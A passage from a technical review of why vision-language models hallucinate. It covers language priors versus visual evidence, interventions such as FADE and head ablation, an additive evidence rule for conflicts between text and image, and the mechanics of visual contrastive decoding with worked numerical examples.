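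On VLind-Bench, a test of language priors, the average distance after that layer had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.15 for the average distance before that layer. This correlation doesn't show whether the model lacked the visual information when it answered wrongly, or had it but didn't use it.

#### The blue banana

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The colour in the image had a higher final logit than the usual colour favoured by the language prior in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

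For each picture, they measured how far the model's hidden state was from its hidden state for an ordinary version, such as a yellow banana. If the models had failed to see the colour, this distance should have been smaller when the models answered with the usual colour. Instead, the average distance for answers that followed the image was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance for answers that followed the prior. The difference was not statistically significant in six of the ten models.

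They also trained simple classifiers to read the colour from the hidden states. The classifiers' AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, was already above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each model and above 0.99 by the middle. The classifiers were almost equally confident whether the model went on to follow the image or the prior.

This is good evidence that the models did not simply miss the colour, but it is correlational, since a classifier may pick up information that later layers can't use. A change of colour is also easy to detect, although the classifier that Vo and colleagues trained to find a fifth leg gives similar evidence for a smaller detail.

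Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that, across seven models, success correlated much more strongly with the gap between the final logits of the two colours (rank correlation 0.85) than with the strength of the model's encoding (0.20). But a model chooses its answer from those logits, so the first correlation was almost bound to be high.

They then used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. While a model processed the image of the blue banana, they replaced the hidden states at one layer with those from the image of the yellow banana. In nine models, replacing them at all positions changed between 60% and 84% of the answers from the colour in the image to the usual colour. Replacing only the last position changed at most 1%, and replacing only the text positions changed at most 2%. Most of the effect came from the image positions.

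This experiment shows that the visual information at those positions controls the answer, but it is weaker evidence of an override. The inserted states come from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" correctly describes the input the model received. We still don't know why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when those positions contain information about a blue banana.

Correcting wrong answers is a better test. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues calculated the average difference between the hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures, then added it to the hidden states for new altered pictures. This method and a more selective version of it raised accuracy in three models by 1.4 to 3.8 points, from baselines between 84% and 88%. In the most successful case, the intervention corrected 14 of the model's roughly 48 errors and introduced 3 new ones, out of 293 answers. These results are for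 the best of five layers in each model. They support the idea that some errors come from how the model uses visual information, but the intervention left most errors in place.

### Where does the prior enter?

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, trace the prior to the feed-forward modules. They used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. It gives the logits the model would produce if it stopped there. By comparing these logits before and after each module, they calculated

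C = Δ(correct answer) − Δ(wrong answer)

where Δ is the change in an answer's logit. A positive C means that the module pushes the model towards the correct answer. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 adversarial questions from POPE and obtained these averages:

| Modules | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
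| Feed-forward, layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

Attention pushed towards the correct answer in both groups, while the feed-forward modules pushed the wrong answers further from it. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence and that feed-forward modules add the language prior. Ten wrong answers are a small basis for this claim. Some part of the model must push it towards any wrong answer it gives, and the calculation shows where this happens but not why. A feed-forward module might be adding a prior or processing poor visual evidence from attention.

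FADE, their remedy, reduces the output of one feed-forward module:

new hidden state = h + (1 − α) · FFN(h)

Here h is the hidden state after attention, FFN(h) is the feed-forward module's output, and α is the share of that output that FADE removes, so an α of 0.6 leaves 40%. This α is unrelated to the contrast strength in contrastive decoding. FADE needs no second run and increased the time per answer by about 3%.

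At layer 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with α at 0.6, average F1 on POPE rose from 85.97 to 86.31. For captions, Guo and colleagues removed the module's whole output at layer 20. CHAIR-S fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects present (78.7%, down from 80.6%). InstructBLIP improved much more, with CHAIR-S falling from 63.4% to 49.2%.

On MME, the perception score of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 1,505.7 to 1,519.0. Ten of those 13 points came from the counting and position subtasks, and two changed answers could account for those ten. The improvement required a small α, 0.02 at layer 17. An α of 0.5 at layer 18 lowered the score by 74 points.

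The modules in layers 16 to 22 evidently do useful work besides contributing to the prior, since weakening some of them made results worse. On POPE, halving the output at layer 17, 19, 20 or 22 gave a slightly lower average F1 than leaving the model unchanged. With captions, removing the output at layer 16 raised CHAIR-S to 60.0%, and removing it at layer 17, 18 or 19 also made the captions worse. The small gains depend on choosing the right layer for each task.

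Newer models often gained little or nothing. The average F1 on POPE rose by 0.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B and did not change in InternVL3-8B. CHAIR-S stayed at 36.6% in Qwen2.5-VL, fell from 57.4% to 55.8% in Qwen3-VL, and rose from 29.2% to 31.0% in InternVL3.

#### Attention heads that carry the prior

Other interventions point to a larger role for attention. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models (3 to 10 billion parameters) pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked, in separate questions, what colour this strawberry is and what colour a strawberry usually is, and kept only the cases in which the model answered both correctly. They then set the output of a small group of attention heads to zero, less than 5% of the total in each model.

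Disabling those heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the image, but changed only 1% to 8% of the answers about the visible colour. Disabling selected feed-forward modules had a weaker effect in every model, so Lietzow and colleagues suggest that these modules amplify the prior after attention heads introduce it.

Their result doesn't refute that of Guo and colleagues, because the two studies used different questions. When the question is about the usual colour, "red" is the right answer, and the heads may just be helping the model follow the instruction. Heads that supply knowledge on request need not cause hallucinations when the question is about the image. The models often made the opposite error in this test. Before any heads were disabled, the models gave the usual colour for only 18% to 56% of the recoloured objects, because they reported the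 colour in the image instead.

### When the prompt contains a false number

A false statement in the prompt can also override what a model sees. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models with about 7 billion parameters, using only pictures in which the model had already counted the objects correctly. The researchers asked the model to describe more objects than the picture showed, for example four waterlilies when there were three.

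When the picture showed two to four objects, the models followed the false number in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was one too high. With more than four objects, they followed it in nearly 80% to 90% of cases, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The models had just given the right number, so a failure to see the objects can't be the whole explanation. But the visual evidence was probably weaker in the pictures with more objects. Even without a misleading prompt, when the true count was five or more, the models gave it a lower probability and neighbouring numbers a higher one. This supports the mixed explanation, in which a model sees well enough to answer a neutral question but not well enough to resist misleading text.

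The researchers then looked for attention heads that carried the false number into the answer. They disabled three heads in Qwen2-VL and ten each in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro by replacing each head's output with its average. The share of answers that repeated the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the share with the true count rose to 71–78%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect.

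The intervention corrected many wrong answers without harming ordinary counting. When the prompt named a false colour, disabling the same heads reduced the share of answers that followed the prompt from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

Many of the heads were in the first layers, long before the layers that Guo et al. and Lietzow et al. identified. Five of the ten most important heads were the same in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which have different image encoders but share a language model. The copying therefore seems to come from the language model. But disabling the heads changed accuracy on POPE by no more than one point. They probably contribute little to ordinary object hallucination, so text may override an image through more than one mechanism.

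### Do models pay too little attention to the image?

Many attempts to reduce hallucination assume that models attend too little to the image. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that text tokens received higher attention scores than image tokens throughout Qwen3-VL-8B, about 2.5 times as high on average. LLaVA-1.6-7B showed the same bias towards text.

The factor of 2.5 refers to scores before the softmax, where only the differences between scores determine how attention is divided. If a text token scores 5 and an image token 2, the text token receives about 20 times as much attention. With scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio is the same, but the text token receives only 1.35 times as much attention. The comparison is also correlational. A model has to process the question, so more attention to text doesn't by itself mean that it underuses the image.

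Experiments that increase attention to the whole image have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues tested PAI, a 2024 method that does this. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered CHAIR-S from 49.8% to 35.6%, but the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 80.6% to 74.8%. In InstructBLIP, accuracy on the random POPE questions about COCO images fell from 87.2% to 69.0%, though Guo and colleagues used the recommended settings, which may not suit that model. Long and colleagues found that PAI raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.3%, although it almost quadrupled the average distance between the hidden states with and without the image.

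Visual attention also does not reliably predict whether an answer is right. Long and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.09 and −0.04 between visual attention and correctness on two tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For InternVL3-8B, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.07.

A model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. Vo and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with altered flags, car logos and three-legged animals. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found the same pattern in the deep layers of several models, and also found that highlighting the regions those layers attended to improved the answers. The CounterCount experiment, which increased attention only to the altered part of an image, also produced modest gains. Both interventions emphasized a relevant region rather than the whole image.

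In the conflicts that Fang and colleagues study, the image often contains the misleading cue. The beach photograph shows men playing volleyball and women playing soccer, so more attention to the whole picture could strengthen the wrong word as well as the right one.

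## What decides whether text or image wins?

Text that contradicts an image can also come from outside the model. A phishing page may show one company's logo while its code names another, or a medical report may describe pneumonia that the X-ray doesn't show. Researchers create such conflicts, usually by pairing an image with a false description, and count how often a model's answer matches the text and how often it matches the image. Their results seem to contradict one another.

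### Conflicting reports

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, reported a "blind faith in text". They gave ten models a question, an image and a description that GPT-4o had written to support a wrong answer, along with a warning that the description might contain errors. They then calculated

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

using only the cases in which the text alone and the image alone led the model to different answers. On everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a ratio of 86%, and the false descriptions cut its accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7%. But Claude Sonnet had a ratio of only 10% and lost no accuracy, so the faith was far from universal even in this study. Training also changed it. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some of them with false descriptions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 71.3% when the description was false. With correct descriptions,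 its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.6%.

Other researchers found models that favour the image. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four 7-billion-parameter models images with conflicting captions and asked them to report one or the other. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the image even when asked about the caption. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested ten models that also accept sound. When text, image and sound all disagreed, eight models chose the image's answer more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the text's answer in 7%.

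Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on the same 2,000 conflicts between text and image. LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in only 13.4% of the cases where its answer clearly followed one or the other, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 tended to follow the image. In all five model families they compared by size, larger models followed the image more often.

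The task matters too. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) showed models the graph of one polynomial and the formula of another, and asked for the roots. The models mostly followed the formula when it was linear, but shifted towards the graph for degree two and above. A fixed preference for text or images can't explain this shift within the same model.

### Relative uncertainty

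How often a model answers from the text depends on both how easily it can use each source and which source it favours when both are equally easy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these factors in *When Modalities Conflict*, using simple pictures of coloured shapes. For a red square, the text might say that the square was blue or, to make it harder, that it had the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They made the pictures harder by shrinking the shape, covering part of it or adding other shapes.

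They first gave the model each source alone and measured the entropy of its answer, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each token. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. They then calculated

relative uncertainty = 2 × (H(text) − H(image)) / (H(text) + H(image))

If the entropy is 0.2 with the text and 0.6 with the image, the result is 2 × (−0.4) / 0.8 = −1. Negative values mean the model is more certain with the text than with the image.

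In all six LLaVA and Qwen models, how often the models followed the text fell steadily as relative uncertainty rose. The models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they followed the text and the image equally often. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models but below zero for the Qwen models, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image for the Qwen models to follow it half the time.

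Counting how often a model follows the image can therefore mislead. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL because more of these images were easy for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point and therefore the stronger preference for images.

Near the balance point, the conflict was also visible inside the models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a version of the logit lens to follow the leading answer from layer to layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched between the text's answer and the image's answer an average of 1.43 times in cases near the balance point, compared with 0.71 times in other cases.

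Entropy measures how certain a model is, but not where that certainty comes from. If a model already favours "blue" before it reads the text, its certainty afterwards comes partly from the prior. To separate the influence of the prior from that of the text or image, we need to measure how far each source moves the model from its prior.

### The additive evidence rule

Psychologists faced a similar problem with human senses. They first described one sense as dominating another, as when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. Later experiments showed that blurring what people saw could change which sense dominated. A model that adds up evidence from each sense explained both results.

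*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) applies this idea to four small open models. Its dataset has 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that support different answers. For "What color is the sky?", for example, the passage describes a grey, overcast sky and the photograph shows a blue one. Of the questions, 1,000 are about scanned documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs and 765 about other real-world scenes.

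They blurred each image at six levels, from 0 to 32 pixels, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the passage's words with random ones, also at six levels. This gives 36 combinations for each question. They ran the models with the question alone, with the passage, with the image and with both, and each time calculated the log-odds of the two answers:

s = ln(P(grey) / P(blue))

A positive s favours the passage's answer and a negative s the image's. (For answers of several tokens, they averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens.)

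#### Derivation

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two answers. It multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be under each answer:

P(grey | text, image) / P(blue | text, image) = [P(text, image | grey) / P(text, image | blue)] × [P(grey) / P(blue)]

Barua and colleagues assume that the model treats the passage and the image as independent once the answer is given. The first ratio then splits into one ratio for the text and one for the image. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

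s(both) = prior + e(text) + e(image)

Here the prior is the log-odds with the question alone, and each e is the logarithm of one source's ratio, which is the evidence from that source. The evidence can be calculated from the runs with a single source. For the passage alone, the same rule gives s(text) = prior + e(text), so

e(text) = s(text) − prior

and likewise for the image. Simply adding s(text) and s(image) would count the prior twice.

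A real model may rely on one source more than this ideal rule prescribes, so the final version gives each source a weight:

s(both) = prior + w(text) × e(text) + w(image) × e(image)

The weights are the same for every question in a dataset, while the evidence varies by question and shrinks as blur or word noise increases.

#### A worked example

Suppose that the sky question has the average values that Barua and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-4B on clean everyday photographs:

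| Source | Evidence or prior | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −0.15 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Passage ("grey") | +6.13 | 0.426 | +2.61 |
| Image ("blue") | −3.01 | 0.756 | −2.28 |
| Sum | | | +0.18 |

Log-odds of 0.18 correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.18) = 0.54 for "grey". The passage narrowly wins, even though the image has the larger weight, because the passage supplies about twice as much evidence. If both weights were 1, the log-odds would be 2.97 and the probability of "grey" would be 0.95.

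With the weights fixed, if blur halves the evidence from the image, the sum rises to 1.32 and the probability of "grey" to 0.79. If word noise instead halves the evidence from the passage, the sum falls to −1.12 and "blue" wins with a probability of 0.75.

### How well the rule predicts

To test the rule, Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights only on inputs with at most one degraded source. They then predicted the log-odds for new questions in which both sources were degraded. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always using the average. It compares the rule with two simpler ones. The first copies the log-odds from whichever source produces the more confident answer when given alone.

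| Model | More confident source only | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The weighted sum clearly predicts best, but it is the only one of the three rules with adjustable parameters. Comparing the other two, which have none, is a fairer test of whether models combine the sources. In that comparison, the unweighted sum scores 0.11 higher for Qwen2.5-VL but only about 0.03 higher for the other models.

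The weights can also improve the fit without favouring either source. For Gemma 3 on documents, nearly equal weights of 0.72 for text and 0.75 for images raised R² from 0.70 to 0.82 by scaling both sources down. Random error in the single-source measurements can also lower the fitted weights, so a weight below 1 doesn't prove that a model underuses a source. The ratio between the two weights is more informative.

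More complicated rules barely improved the fit. A term that let the effect of the passage depend on the image added at most 0.001 to R², which supports the assumption that the two sources add up. Fitting the prior's weight and adding a constant raised R² by at most 0.017. The weighted sum also worked for three larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters and R² from 0.76 to 0.87.

The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out random pixels instead of blurring the image, and made the passages vaguer instead of scrambling their words. For example, a passage that named a skier's brand as Rossignol became one about a well-known French make. With the old weights, R² stayed within 0.021 of the value for newly fitted weights. This is good evidence that the weights describe the model and the type of question, not just the model's reaction to blur.

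### Why text can win with less weight

The next table compares text with images using two ratios, with ranges across the three datasets. A weight ratio below 1 means the model gives more weight to images. An evidence ratio above 1 means clean passages provided stronger evidence than clean images.

| Model | Text weight / image weight | Text evidence / image evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
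| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

The text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence in every case, so a model that weights both sources equally will usually follow the text. Gemma 3 weights them nearly equally and usually follows the text. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V give images more weight, which reduces the text's advantage but doesn't always eliminate it.

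Differences in the strength of the evidence can also explain why a model favours the image on some tasks and the text on others. Qwen3.5 leans towards the image on documents and towards the text on real-world scenes, although it gives images more weight than text on both. On documents, the text evidence is 1.44 times as strong as the visual evidence, and the image contributes slightly more after weighting. On real-world scenes, the text evidence is 2.88 times as strong, and the text contributes almost twice as much as the image after weighting.

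"Blind faith in text" may therefore be largely a response to strong textual evidence. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the image when they were certain about it and uncertain about the text. In the polynomial experiment, harder formulas may have provided weaker evidence, or the models may have changed how much weight they gave to text and image. Nobody has measured the strength of the evidence there, so we can't tell which.

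The factor of 1.4 to 3.8 partly reflects how Barua and colleagues built the test. The passages state their answer outright, while the model has to find the other answer in the image. The researchers also resized every image to roughly the pixel count of a 525 × 525 square, so the average document scan lost more than 90% of its pixels, which probably made small print harder to read. With sharper scans or vaguer passages, the model might follow the image more often.

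Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, show that the material affects whether corrupting the text or the image has the larger effect. They paired the text of one arithmetic problem with a picture of another problem's text, and charts with reports that contradicted them. On arithmetic, corrupting the text moved the log-odds of Idefics3-8B towards the image by 4.8, while corrupting the picture moved them towards the text by only 0.75. On charts, corrupting the image had the larger effect (7.4, compared with 4.5 for the text). Five of six open models were more affected by corrupted text on arithmetic, and all six showed the reverse on charts, as did GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in their written answers. The additive rule allows such a reversal if the corruption removes different amounts of evidence or if the weights differ between tasks, but it doesn't predict which pattern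 will occur.

A model can add up evidence from text and image and still give an answer that follows only one of them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, had six models combine a picture containing a ruler with a sentence that stated an interval. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of that interval. A model that seemed on average to give the image a weight of 0.3 was often copying the text in most of its answers and reading the picture in the rest. This is compatible with the additive rule, which determines how probable each answer is and doesn't require the model to choose a value in between.

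### A passage is not a prior

Zhang, Ma and colleagues link LLaVA-1.5's preference for text to earlier findings of a severe language prior. But they supplied a passage with every image and designed their benchmark to keep the model's own knowledge out of the answer, so they measured how readily a model accepts a statement in the prompt.

A passage in the prompt differs from the language prior because it contains information about the case at hand and may be right. If a user writes that a car is red but looks orange under the streetlights, the model should probably believe the text. The language prior is present before the model reads any passage. The additive rule treats the two as separate terms, which can favour opposite answers. The distinction also matters for visual contrastive decoding, because a run with a degraded image still includes both the passage and the prior.

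Experiments support the separation. Xie and Alanwar also showed their six models photographs of recoloured objects, such as a purple banana, and asked for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object". Naming the banana lowered the probability of the visible colour by only 0.04 to 0.09, which is small compared with the frequent copying in the ruler task. The tasks are too different to compare directly, and this method doesn't capture the whole prior because a model can recognize a banana without being given its name. But the attention heads that copied a false number from the prompt in an earlier experiment also had almost no effect on POPE, where the prompt contains no false statement.

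A passage can suppress a fact that a model has learned. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports that when the prompt names a person or thing in words, early attention to a conflicting passage weakens the stored fact in later feed-forward modules. When an image shows the person or thing instead, this suppression is weaker, and models answer from stored knowledge noticeably more often.

Barua and colleagues did not vary stored knowledge separately from the passage and the image. Most of their questions are about details such as an invoice number, where a model has little reason to prefer one answer in advance. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average prior was between −0.15 and 0.17, with a standard deviation of about 1. In the caption about the orange shirt, by contrast, the prior for the wrong colour was above 9. The rule may also need adjusting for strong priors. When they let the prior have its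 own weight, that weight was near 1 for three models but between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5.

Their scores also compare two fixed answers, while a model in normal use can write anything. As a check, they let the models reason and then choose between the two answers, and discarded the 20% to 25% of cases in which swapping the option letters changed the choice. In the rest, the choice matched the log-odds 75% to 82% of the time. They matched much more often when the log-odds were far from zero, so the rule predicts what a model will write least reliably when the two sources are almost evenly balanced.

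## How does visual contrastive decoding work?

If the effects of the language prior and the visual evidence add together, giving the visual evidence more weight should correct some errors. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced in November 2023, tries to do this without retraining the model. For every token, the model runs twice, once on the original image and once on a copy with random noise. The language prior should affect both runs equally, while the noise weakens the visual evidence in the second. The difference between the two runs' logits should then reflect the image's contribution, and VCD adds a multiple of that difference to the original logits.

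### Two earlier methods

The idea of subtracting one run from another came from text generation. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran a large language model, the "expert", alongside a small one from the same family, the "amateur". Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so Li and colleagues looked for tokens that the expert rates much higher than the amateur does:

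score = log p(expert) − log p(amateur)

In one example, the expert tended to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. After the subtraction, "1961" had the highest score. Human judges rated the text from contrastive decoding as more coherent 2.6 times as often as the text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the most probable tokens.

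Li, Holtzman and colleagues point out that one model can be both expert and amateur if the amateur run receives only the end of the preceding text. VCD also uses one model for both, but its amateur run receives the complete text and a degraded image.

VCD's formula resembles one from image generation. Diffusion models create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained such a model to estimate the noise both with a label, such as "malamute", and without one. They then combined the two estimates:

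guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with label − w × estimate without label

A larger w produces images that match the label more clearly but vary less. On small images, raising w from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which is higher for images that a classifier can easily recognize, from 54 to 260. But FID, which measures distance from real images, worsened from 1.8 to 26.2. The best FID, 1.55, came from a w of 0.1.

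Ho and Salimans randomly left out the label during training, so their model learned to work without it. VCD involves no training, so the model has not been taught to treat a noisy image as missing evidence.

### What noise brings out

VCD works only if noise weakens the visual evidence and lets the prior take over. Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. The model has to complete the sentence "The color of the banana is ...", and these are its logits:

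| Token | Original image | Noised image |
|---|---|---|
| black | 16.72 | 12.57 |
| dark | 14.45 | 11.84 |
| green | 12.30 | 13.57 |
| yellow | 11.27 | 14.74 |

With the original image, "black" leads "yellow" by 5.45. With the noised image, "yellow" leads by 2.17, so the model favours the usual colour when the visual evidence is weak. The example shows how noise brings out the prior, but VCD had no error to correct because the model was already right about the original image.

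Leng and colleagues also counted false mentions of objects in COCO images with and without noise. Noise led to more false mentions of objects that are frequent in COCO, and of people, cups and bottles, which often appear with dining tables. They charted only a few common objects of each kind, so we can't tell whether noise increases false mentions of rare objects just as much. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE also fell as they added more noise, but this is weaker support for the premise, since any model that uses the image should do worse when it is hard to see.

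Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, made a similar comparison by removing the image. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 COCO photographs and recorded, at each token, the highest score of any object in the picture and the highest score of any absent object. With the image, these scores averaged 24.5 for objects in the picture and 20.2 for absent objects. Without it, absent objects averaged slightly higher (22.7 to 21.8), as the premise predicts.

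At the 190 points where the model named a false object, however, absent objects led by 4.4 with the image and 5.0 without it. Removing the image hardly changed their lead, so on average, contrasting the two runs would have had little difference to amplify where the model most needed correcting. Individual errors may differ from this average, and adding noise to the image may have a different effect from removing it.

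### The procedure

To make the noised copy, VCD uses the process by which diffusion models turn training images into noise. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve:

v(t) = √(1 − γ) × v(t − 1) + √γ × noise

Here v(0) is the original image, v(t) is the image after t steps, and γ sets the amount of noise per step. After T steps, the original pixel values are multiplied by (1 − γ)^(T/2), and the rest is noise. Leng and colleagues used 999 steps for POPE and 500 for MME.

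The paper gives γ, the amount of noise added at each step, as 0.1, but this is hard to reconcile with its figures. At that value, only 7% of the original signal would remain after 50 steps and practically nothing after 500. Yet the probabilities for the black banana kept changing between 500 and 900 steps, so the actual noise per step was probably much smaller.

With the noised copy ready, VCD produces an answer as follows:

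1. The model computes logits for the next token from the original image, the question and the answer so far.
2. It computes a second set of logits from the noised image and exactly the same text.
3. The program removes every token that is too improbable in the original run.
4. It combines the two sets of logits for the remaining tokens.
5. The softmax turns the results into probabilities, and the decoding rule picks a token.
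6. The program adds this token to the text for both runs and returns to the first step.

The noised run only gives logits for continuing the text that the combined process has already produced, so it never writes an answer of its own.

The formula in the fourth step is

contrasted logit = (1 + α) × original logit − α × noised logit

or, rearranged,

contrasted logit = original logit + α × (original logit − noised logit)

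The contrast strength α is 1 by default, and setting it to 0 leaves the original logits unchanged. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's original probability by (original probability / noised probability)^α, and the softmax then rescales the results to sum to one.

#### The adaptive plausibility constraint

The third step is necessary partly because the model's predictions from a noisy image still reflect correct grammar and common sense. An improbable token can also gain from the contrast because it is even less probable in the noised run. Li, Holtzman and colleagues found an extreme case in text generation. The token "NetMessage" made no sense in the context, but it received the highest score of all because its probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the expert model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the amateur model, a ratio of almost 40,000.

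Their solution, which VCD adopts, is the adaptive plausibility constraint. It keeps a token only if

p(token) ≥ β × p(most probable token)

where both probabilities come from the original run. The default β is 0.1, so a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the leading one. In logits, it must be within ln(10) = 2.3 points of the leader.

The constraint also prevents errors when both models are confident in the right token. After the first part of the word "unicorn", both of Li and colleagues' models gave the rest of the word a probability of about 0.99. The difference between the models was therefore almost zero, and bad continuations scored higher. The constraint removed every token except the right one. VCD is less prone to this error, because its formula leaves a token's logit unchanged when both runs give it the same logit.

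The number of tokens that pass depends on the leading token's probability in the original run. If that probability is above 1 / (1 + β), or 91% at the default setting, no other token can pass and VCD can't change the answer. If it is 50%, at most ten others can pass. This limits which errors VCD can correct. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B named a false object in Cho and Kim's test, an object from the picture was among the 50 most probable tokens in 63.2% of cases and among the top 500 in 95.8%, but many of those tokens would have been too improbable to pass.

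### A worked example

Suppose a model is given an image of a black banana but assigns "yellow" a slightly higher logit than "black". The logits in this example are invented, and α and β have their default values.

| Token | Original logit | Original probability | Noised logit | Contrasted logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 5.0 | 58% | 4.8 | 2 × 5.0 − 4.8 = 5.2 | 23% |
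| black | 4.6 | 39% | 2.8 | 2 × 4.6 − 2.8 = 6.4 | 77% |
| green | 2.0 | 3% | 3.0 | removed | 0% |

The constraint keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 5.8%, a tenth of that of "yellow", so it removes "green", which has 3%. Adding noise to the image lowers the logit of "yellow" by 0.2 and that of "black" by 1.8, which suggests that "black" depended much more on the image. After the contrast, the logit of "black" is 1.2 higher than that of "yellow". Greedy decoding now selects "black" instead of "yellow", and direct sampling selects "black" 77% of the time instead of 39%.

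Now suppose that the noised logit for "black" is 4.7 instead of 2.8, perhaps because a dark, blurry shape still looks black. The contrasted logit for "black" is then 2 × 4.6 − 4.7 = 4.5, while "yellow" stays at 5.2. The lead of "yellow" grows from 0.4 to 0.7, and its probability rises from 58% to 67%, so this time VCD makes the error more likely.

#### When the right token gains

The two cases differ in how noise affects "black" relative to "yellow". For any right token A and wrong token B, define the drop Δ as the original logit minus the noised logit. Subtracting the contrasted logit of B from that of A gives

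new lead of A = old lead of A + α × (Δ(A) − Δ(B))

The right token gains on its rival only if noise lowers the right token's logit more than the rival's. Chen and colleagues state the same condition in *CONCOR*. In the first case, the logit of "black" drops by 1.8 and that of "yellow" by 0.2, so "black" gains 1.6 points. In the second, the logit of "black" rises by 0.1 (a drop of −0.1), so "black" loses 0.3 points.

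VCD helps whenever the noised run favours the right answer less than the original run does, even if the noised run still gives the right answer. To correct a wrong answer, the gain must also exceed the wrong token's original lead. In the first case, "black" starts 0.4 behind, so any α above 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25 is enough. Raising α makes the change larger but can't make a harmful change helpful.

The real black banana easily meets the condition. With α at 1, the lead of "black" over "yellow" would grow from 5.45 to 13.07, but "yellow" is so far behind in the original run that the constraint removes it anyway. Of the other three colours in the figure, only "dark" narrowly passes the constraint.

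### What happens to the prior

The additive rule of Barua and colleagues suggests that VCD doesn't remove the prior, even though it subtracts a run that relies heavily on it. The rule treats the log-odds of two answers as the sum of the prior and the evidence. The following calculation is an idealization and doesn't come from Leng and colleagues' paper.

Take the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one. Let E be the visual evidence, including its weight, and let P be the prior. If the prompt contains a passage, its evidence belongs in P as well. Assume that noise reduces the visual evidence to a share r and leaves P unchanged. Then:

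- original run: E + P
- noised run: rE + P
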